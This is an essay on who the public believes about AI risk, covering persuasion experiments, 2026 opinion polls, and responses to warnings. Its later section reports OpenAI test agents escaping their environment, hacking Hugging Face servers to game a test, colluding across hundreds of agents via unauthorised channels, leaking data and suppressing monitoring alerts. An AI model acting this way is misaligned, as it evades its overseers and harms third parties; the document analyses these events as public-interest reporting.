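Psychologists have known for decades that speakers gain credibility by arguing against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students a newspaper interview with a criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. In one version he wanted more lenient courts, and he persuaded nobody; opinion moved slightly the other way. In the other he wanted stricter courts, and he was about as persuasive as a respected public official who made the same argument. Textbooks, including Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, still cite the study to show that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

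Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that a speaker's persuasiveness depends on what the audience expects him to say. Their participants read a politician's speech that took the environmental side in a dispute over pollution. They found the speech more persuasive, and the politician less biased, when they had reason to expect him to side with business. People seem to reason that if neither a speaker's background nor his audience explains his position, the facts probably do.

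This reasoning fits AI developers less well than it first appears, because many people can think of a way for a developer to profit from alarm, whereas Napolitano had no obvious way to profit from harsher sentences. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% thought that the regulations AI companies propose for their own industry mainly serve the companies, and 9% thought that they mainly protect the public. Another third said they did not know enough to judge. Verasight asked about proposed regulations, not warnings, but people who doubt the proposals will probably doubt the warnings too.

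Surprise also wears off. In 2023, few people had ever heard an AI executive speak of extinction. After more than three years of such warnings, listeners who expect them no longer wonder why an executive would give one, so the warnings may have lost some of their extra credibility, even if the executives are as sincere as ever.

Party loyalty can count as an interest too. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to refute the rumour that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who received care. Denials worked best when they came from Republicans, who might have gained from letting the rumour spread. For a conservative audience, the most believable advocate of AI regulation may therefore be someone who normally opposes regulation.

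### Owning up first

A developer can also speak against its interest by admitting a fault before anyone else reveals it. Lawyers call this *stealing thunder*. In 1993 Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal trial. The first left out a damaging fact about the defendant, the second had the prosecutor raise it, and the third had the defence lawyer raise it before the prosecutor repeated it. The fact hurt the defendant less when his own lawyer raised it first. A second experiment with 148 students found the same for a witness in a civil case. Volunteering the bad news apparently helped because it made the students trust that side more.

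Companies seem to benefit in the same way. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 2005 that students found a company more credible if it had announced its own crisis than if the news had come from someone else. Students who found the company more credible also thought the crisis was less severe, even though the facts were the same in both versions. A company's frankness may be a good reason to trust it more, but it doesn't make the crisis less serious. An AI developer that promptly announces a dangerous failure could therefore leave the public too relaxed about it.

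The benefit is also easily lost. In a 2003 study by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams, volunteering bad news, known as "stealing thunder", stopped working when the opposing lawyer told mock jurors it was a tactic. Critics of AI companies give the public a similar explanation whenever they call a safety report marketing. People who accept that explanation may give a developer no credit for candour, even when it is genuine.

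None of these experiments involved a warning about the future. When a company admits that its model broke into another firm's computers, investigators can check the claim and the company may have to pay for the damage, but a warning that some future model could end civilisation admits no wrongdoing. Researchers have good evidence that admitting fault helps credibility and much weaker evidence that warning about future harm does. Developers often do both in the same week, so an experiment that tested the two separately would be worth running.

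### An incident in place of three executives

The most suggestive evidence on who is believed about AI catastrophe comes from Engagious, the firm that had people turn dials as they listened to messages about AI. It ran two rounds of groups, on 28 and 29 July 2026 and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable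 persuasive effect" and that the new story worked with both men and women, and with both liberals and conservatives.

One explanation is that conservatives distrust technology executives. Another is that an event is more persuasive than anyone's opinion, because listeners can draw their own conclusion from it without first deciding whether to trust Musk. The groups' responses do not distinguish between these explanations. The August script also added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. The news had also changed in the two weeks between the rounds, and even participants who had never heard of Hugging Face may have picked up a gloomier mood from their friends or their phones.

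Engagious also does not report the number of participants or their dial scores. People in a focus group hear one another, so one forceful person can sway the whole room. Ten people in a group therefore provide much less information than ten people interviewed separately. A proper test would randomly assign people, in the same week, to hear about the executives, the incident or neither, with the rest of the script unchanged. The group that heard neither would show whether the executives' names had put conservatives off or had merely failed to persuade them.

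Engagious also does not say who paid for its report. The report calls the script for regulation "pro-safety" and the rival script "opposition", so the client probably wanted to promote safeguards. That matters most for the opposition script. Participants did not believe many of its promises of better health, more food and a stronger economy, but supporters of AI might have written a more convincing script. The opposition script's failure is therefore weak evidence about how well reassurance works.

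A finding from July depends less on comparing the two rounds. Participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- Developers must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must be able to switch off an AI system in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does not act.
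- Citizens get more say over data centres.

Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucrats. Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the measures. So believing the speaker may matter less to policy support than campaigners suppose, since a person who thinks Altman is a salesman can still want an off switch.

### Experiments that change only the speaker

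An experiment can isolate the effect of the speaker by attributing the same words to different sources. Brodeur and colleagues did this in 2025 with claims about AI's effect on the environment. They told some participants that AI could cut energy use in buildings and others that it could use as much electricity as a whole country. One version of each text cited a scientist or scientific study, and the other cited a news article.

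The source made almost no difference. On a scale from −100 to +100, the good news raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and 20.7 when it came from the news. The bad news lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The source had a significant effect on only one of more than a dozen outcomes. People became keener on an AI-enabled fridge if scientists had delivered the good news. With that many outcomes and two kinds of message, chance alone should produce about one such result.

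People may still care who warns them about AI. The journalists were reporting scientists' work, so the two sources differed mainly in how directly they spoke, and neither had anything to sell. The claims about energy were also fairly dull and came with precise figures, so readers had less reason to rely on their opinion of the speaker than they would with a claim about the end of the world, where they have nothing else to go on.

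No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared executives, independent scientists, officials and whistleblowers who give the same warning about AI catastrophe. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) asked American voters about statements by well-known people but left off the names, so its results measure the appeal of the words alone. Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment won 60% agreement, Altman's hope that AI will speed up science won 38%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear, won 32%. Repeating the survey with the names attached would show how much each name changes agreement.

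A fuller experiment would not be difficult, but it would need many participants. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (*d* = 0.2) between two groups. Testing four kinds of speaker, each giving either a warning or a reassurance, would require eight groups, or about 3,150 people. To find out whether the gap between warning and reassurance depends on the speaker, researchers would need about twice as many people in each group, or 6,300 in all. They should also ask participants what they think the speaker stands to gain, because the whole dispute depends on that.

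The number of people who view a whistleblower's warning about AI does not show whether they believe it, or whether they should. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three researchers who left AI companies with public warnings. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million, and Jacob Coxon's that September had more than 100 million. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres, and that ideas can spread in what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Both true and false claims can spread this way.

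### Can a company's own rules weaken the demand for laws?

Companies can also reassure the public by regulating themselves. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that even modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced the demand for strict laws among voters, environmental activists and government officials.

In Malhotra (2019), researchers asked people how much they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme and asked again. Companies would use 70% recycled plastic in a deep programme and 30% in a shallow one, and either the whole industry or only half of it would take part. People paid more attention to how many companies joined than to what the companies had promised. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases if companies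 did nothing, in 16% if the whole industry adopted the shallow programme, and in 4% if it adopted the deep one. The shallow programme gave the industry about four-fifths of the political benefit for less than half of the recycled plastic.

By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019) found in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* that when companies announced a change in their practices, support for a law requiring that change sometimes rose, depending on people's politics. The two results may be compatible, because Malhotra and his colleagues asked about laws much stricter than what the companies had offered, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require all companies to do what some already did. A voluntary step may make a much stricter law seem unnecessary but make a law that matches it seem reasonable. If AI follows this pattern, developers who publish safety policies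 would weaken support for a pause and strengthen support for a law requiring every developer to have one.

Nobody appears to have tested either effect for AI. Polls do show that people prefer public rules when given the choice. In a seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that citizens generally favoured public governance over self-regulation. American voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But these results don't show how hard people will push for public rules once self-regulation is already in place. The voters in Malhotra's study may well have preferred public rules too, and a modest promise still weakened their support for them.

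In the same American poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the AI Policy Institute offered standards as an alternative. This is weak evidence that milder measures can displace harsher ones, because adding an option to a question nearly always takes support from the others, and voters were not reacting to anything a company had done.

AI developers might find it harder than packaging firms to get this benefit. The effect was strongest when every company joined, and a voluntary agreement on AI would have to include foreign rivals and firms that release their models for anyone to modify. The public is also suspicious of AI companies' motives. But an empty promise from an AI developer could go undetected for longer, because hardly anyone can see whether a developer has secured its models, whereas shoppers can check a bottle's label for recycled plastic.

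Who is believed matters in practice because developers have disclosed little evidence of keeping some of their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight commitments made in 2023. The average was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a stolen model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since companies have reasons to keep security details private. A voter who stopped demanding a law because of the 2023 commitments would have had no way of knowing whether those companies were protecting their model weights.

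## What opinion surveys show about AI risk, trust and regulation

The share of Americans who fear that AI could wipe out humanity depends heavily on the question asked. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from earlier that month in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. But in a poll from around the start of June, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely.

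Other polls published between August and October asked different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers the pace of AI, using a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers fears that AI models will act on their own, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people think the risks are. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* covers Britain. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the oldest interviews. The table quotes Pew's wording and paraphrases the rest.

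| Pollster | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June, published in August | 3,488 US adults | Does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make you feel more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
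| CBS News | Published 18 September | Americans | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| YouGov, United States | 18–21 September | Americans | How serious are the risks of AI? | Very serious: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
| YouGov, Britain | September | Britons | How worried are you about AI's impact? | Increasingly worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
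| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

### Why "concerned", "likely" and "moderate risk" give different numbers

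Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity may be very concerned and call it a significant risk, but will not say that it is likely. That person would count towards Quinnipiac's 73% and Politico's 63%, but not towards the 27% in June.

The three results could come from one public whose views never changed. All three figures would result if 27% thought extinction was likely, another 36% thought it unlikely but a real risk, and another 10% thought the risk was small but worried anyway.

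"Concerned" is the hardest of these words to interpret, because it combines how likely people think an outcome is with how bad it would be. Hoes and Gilardi had the same problem in their first experiment. Quinnipiac also asks whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to accept than a claim that it will. In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. Some people will take "realistic" to mean possible, and others probable.

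Headlines can blur these differences further. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) refers to the Politico poll, but calling a risk moderate does not necessarily mean fearing it.

Support for a pause also depends on how many options a survey offers. When Politico's pollster offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Apparently, many people who choose a pause over continuing would accept a slowdown.

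### What has changed since 2023

Differences in wording matter less when a pollster repeats the same question. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT became popular during those months of 2023, and the Statement on AI Risk appeared that May, so both may have contributed to the rise. The overall share has stayed flat since then, but Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern among young adults has kept rising.

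Pew's question is about daily life, so it may miss a change in fear of extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked again that November, the figure was 43%. The extinction statement came out between the two surveys, but concern was slightly lower after it. The statement may still have had an effect, since concern may have been unusually high in April, after the widely reported call for a moratorium in March.

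Concern then seems to have fallen further before it recovered. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey in late 2024 in which 36% were concerned about the end of the human race, and YouGov (2025) reported a rise after March 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

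In other survey series, unease about ordinary harms was growing well before September 2026. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives rose 11 points in a year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked twice in 2026 whether the government had done enough to regulate AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

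| Repeated question | First reading | Later reading | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) | – |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | – |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) | – |
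| Concerned that AI will end the human race: liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | – | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | – | 44% |

### Did the September warnings change people's minds?

In September 2026, several prominent people in the AI industry warned that the technology could kill everyone. To show that these warnings changed public opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after them, then rule out other causes.

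Opinion surveys can be published months after people answer them. Pew released *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) on 29 October, but the interviews took place in June. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported in September that 64% of Americans expected AI to undermine people's sense of purpose, but the survey took place in May. Both surveys predate the September warnings, so they cannot show how people responded to them.

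Polls that ask similar questions may also not be directly comparable. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. However, 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", an answer that hardly anyone gave AP-NORC. If those people had divided in the same way as everyone else, Pew would have found 75%. In May, YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question. Whether the belief that AI is moving too fast appears to have held steady or fallen after the warnings depends on which earlier poll is used.

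YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from early 2026, reports that 41% feared the end of the human race. The question was about "a technology" rather than AI, so the figure does not belong in the AI series as a baseline.

Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm or good in daily life comes closest to a proper comparison. The share who expected more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September. If the September sample was about as large as March's 1,397 people, these results rule out a rise of more than two or three points over those six months. That counts against a large general shift in attitudes, but people could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do them more harm in daily life.

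Annenberg's survey is a better model for measuring change because 1,241 people answered it twice, in February or March and again in June or July. Re-interviewing the same people removes the chance differences between two samples. A pollster would need about 1,570 people in each of two separate surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, but only about 700 people interviewed twice if their answers were as stable as those of Annenberg's respondents on data centres. The drawback is that a first interview may lead people to pay more attention to news about AI.

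Even a perfect pair of surveys would leave other explanations for a change in opinion. If the first was in June and the second in late September, the difference between them would also include the effect of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fear for jobs had been growing for longer. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, all before September. Opinion about AI can therefore move fast without a wave of extinction warnings.

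Pollsters could separate some of these causes. A survey in August would distinguish the break-in from the warnings. If the warnings were responsible, fear of extinction should also have risen within days, and by more than fear for jobs. A pollster already running a survey when the first warning made the news could compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Annenberg's summer survey went out in two batches of about 650 people, one in June and one in July, so it could have supported such a comparison if something dramatic had happened between them.

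Opposite shifts in opinion can also cancel out in an average. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC's figures in late September were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. Some of that difference may come from the change of pollster. But if Democrats listened to the warnings and Republicans listened to President Trump's dismissal of them, both messages could have had large effects while the national figure hardly moved.

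So the polls do not show whether the September warnings changed opinion. The best evidence that fear of extinction rose is the change among liberals, but the two readings were taken three years apart.

### Whom people trust on AI

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that people have become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

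Yet about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans must distrust these leaders and still think their warnings are sincere. A person can believe that an executive is frightened of his own product and, for that reason, not want him in charge of it. This is the best evidence so far on the two readings of a developer's warning, though people who think a speaker is sincere may still think he is wrong.

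People also think AI companies have mixed motives. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine.

These polls ask about AI companies as a group, so they cannot show whether people trust Anthropic more than OpenAI. An older survey did ask about named companies. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, with about half of the public expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Facebook ranked lowest, and more than four in ten had no confidence in it. OpenAI was little known then and appeared as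 an example of a non-profit. The ranking may have changed since, but it suggests that people distinguish between companies when asked about them individually.

The public trusts politicians on AI little more than it trusts executives. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling the issue. Both parties scored higher in an April poll by Fox News (2026), in which 51% of registered voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans. Nearly everyone in that poll picked a party, but a voter who thinks both would do badly can still say which would do worse. AP-NORC's question is therefore more informative about trust.

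Wording also affects which level of government people prefer. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry came first only because support for government oversight was split among three options, which together drew 61%, close to the 62% who preferred government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll. When Annenberg asked people to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and a third were not sure.

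### How trust and fear relate to support for regulation

Support for regulating AI stays high across many question wordings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 80% of voters preferred a careful approach even when the alternative was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Support was lower in the Annenberg survey, where 68% said there was too little regulation, but that view was shared by 58% of Republicans.

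People who trust neither party still want more rules, perhaps because they trust companies even less. Another possible explanation is that Quinnipiac asked about "independent" standards, which let respondents imagine whichever overseer they preferred.

In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (April 2025), Justin Bullock, Janet Pauketat and colleagues studied how perceived risk and trust relate to support for AI regulation. They used 2023 responses to the AIMS survey, which asks Americans about artificial intelligence, morality and sentience. People who saw more risk in AI were more in favour of slowing its development and banning some advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government more. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less in favour of restrictions.

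The survey cannot show that frightening people, or turning them against AI companies, increases support for regulation. People who already favour regulation may describe AI as dangerous to justify their position, or something else, such as party loyalty, may shape both answers.

The 2026 polls show how the second explanation could work. Suppose that fear has no effect on views of regulation, so 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans want more of it whether they are worried or calm, matching Annenberg's totals for the two parties. Suppose also that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans are worried, as in YouGov's September poll. With equal numbers in each party, 72% of worried people would want more regulation, compared with 67% of calm people. The five-point gap would arise only because Democrats make up a larger share of the worried group than of the calm group.

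Researchers can adjust for party, but not for influences they did not measure. The link with trust in government may also have changed since 2023, when a Democrat was president. Under Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, the people who trust the federal government most may be the least likely to want new rules.

Randomised experiments are better evidence of cause. In the one by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement about jobs raised demand for political intervention, at least for a while, which suggests that fear can increase support. The AIMS data are consistent with that result but add little evidence for it.

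### Support and salience

A person can support a rule without caring much whether it passes. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, and AI has ranked low. Battiston and colleagues, who surveyed people in late 2024, mention AI's low salience in their paper's title. It appears to have still been low at the start of June 2026, when only 6% of voters in a poll described by Jain named AI as one of their top two issues.

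Few of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their top issues. Of all voters surveyed, 27% thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI as a top issue. The remaining 2% or so are roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, barely more than the share of voters in general who ranked AI as a top issue.

Some respondents may not have believed what they told the pollster. Others may expect extinction in a century but worry more about a rent increase next month. Some may think that neither they nor their representatives can do anything. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), brought up the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Witte's theory predicts such resignation when people see a threat but no remedy.

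People who rate an AI risk as important may still worry more about other risks. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and the survey did not make them choose between the two. When pollsters do require a choice, loss of control tends to rank below other concerns. In research for the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, voters leaned towards economic disruption as the greater worry. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

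The June poll came before both the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings, so AI may have become a more salient issue since. Evidence from outside the polls is thin, and most of it concerns data centres. Fortune reported that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November midterm elections. Its photograph of supporters of AI restrictions shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. That fits the earlier contrast between PauseAI's small march in London and the much larger number of signatures against one Pennsylvania data centre.

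The polls do not show whether fear of AI changed anyone's vote. So few people trusted either party on the issue that even a voter who put AI first might not have known which one to choose.

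## What happened when AI experts warned or reassured the public in 2026

Opinion surveys record what people thought on a given day, but they rarely show how the public, courts and governments responded to a particular statement. This section therefore looks at what happened after the best-known warnings and reassurances of 2025 and 2026. Each case has nothing to compare it with, so it can suggest that a statement had an effect but can seldom prove it.

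### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and searched Hugging Face's servers for material that would help them pass the test.

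OpenAI says it discovered on 20 July that its models were involved in the break-in, and it disclosed this within a day. In the experiments on "stealing thunder", companies gained credibility by announcing their own crises. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and OpenAI was first only in revealing who was responsible, so it could expect at most part of that benefit.

Its account of the incident then changed as it learned more.

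| Early statement by OpenAI | Later information |
|---|---|
| 21 July: the models were after the test's solutions | August: outside investigators found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked |
| 28 July: "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed passwords or keys at other services | September: OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about various kinds of activity |
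| 28 July: no other activity as severe, on the evidence so far | September: still true |
| 26 August: the July events did not affect customer data | September: a wider review found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and OpenAI was removing user images from hosting sites |

None of these pairs is a direct contradiction. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes dozens of notices, some of them for milder cases such as agents posting unwanted material on websites, and the August statement about customer data referred only to July. But someone who remembered "a small number" and then heard "dozens" could easily feel misled. The claim about severity has held up best, and OpenAI had limited it to what its review had found by then. The vaccine experiments suggest that qualifying a claim this way protects trust. Nobody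 seems to have surveyed the same people in July and September, so it is unknown whether the revisions reduced trust in OpenAI.

The company also admitted that it had missed warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. In Eiser and White's experiment, managers who openly admitted a miss lost less trust than those who concealed one. It is harder to say how careless the staff were, because their decision was more reasonable than it looks now if most alerts of this kind had turned out to be harmless.

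In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the break-in as a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The phrase understates the incident, since a warning shot is meant to miss and OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. It also presents the problem as one that everyone shares. OpenAI added that many other models would soon be as capable, which is probably right, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The public could take the phrase as an admission of fault or as a way of sharing the blame.

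Three outsiders, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the whole group cheat.

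The investigators took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week in July, and agreed that the company could remove any non-public information. They say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their work is more independent than a company's own account but less independent than an air-crash inquiry, whose investigators do not need the airline's permission to publish.

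Experts disagreed about what the break-in showed. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent had gone rogue and said it had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. One of the three investigators later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was a major warning shot and might be the last. Woodward spoke five weeks before the investigators published their findings, and he was right that the agents were trying to pass a test rather than rebel. But hundreds of agents that will join an attack they recognise as wrong in order to pass a test are dangerous, whether or not they count as rogue.

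Little is known about how the wider public responded. Few of the people in Engagious's August focus groups had heard of the break-in. Those who had may also have been reacting to other news, such as that month's nationwide protests against data centres, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covers.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public, and he wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that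 every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warning signs in May and June support his view, but hindsight makes them look clearer than they were. A court could correct for this by asking what a careful company would have done on 27 June with the information it had then.

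Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. He cites its disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency, which could be fair despite these disclosures, because a company can disclose a great deal and still conceal something worse. But other developers may conclude that disclosing problems gives evidence to people who sue them. If they then report fewer incidents, the public will not be able to tell whether a company is safe or just isn't reporting its problems.

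The break-in contributed to this lawsuit. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation of the incident that was under way by the end of September. But the break-in did not start the litigation against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, and by November at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot.

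Officials can also distort a story as they repeat it, like the participants in Jagiello and Hills's chains. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. The model that drove the attack was internal, and OpenAI says it never intended to release it. A reader could reasonably think that the company had sold a dangerous product, when the danger came from testing an internal model.

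### Jacob Coxon and the colleague who agreed with him

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He called for a coordinated slowdown, which he said might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

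Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt. His denial is weak evidence by itself, since a marketer would also make it. Support from people who still worked at Anthropic was more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, also confirmed that developers believe their technology could cause extinction.

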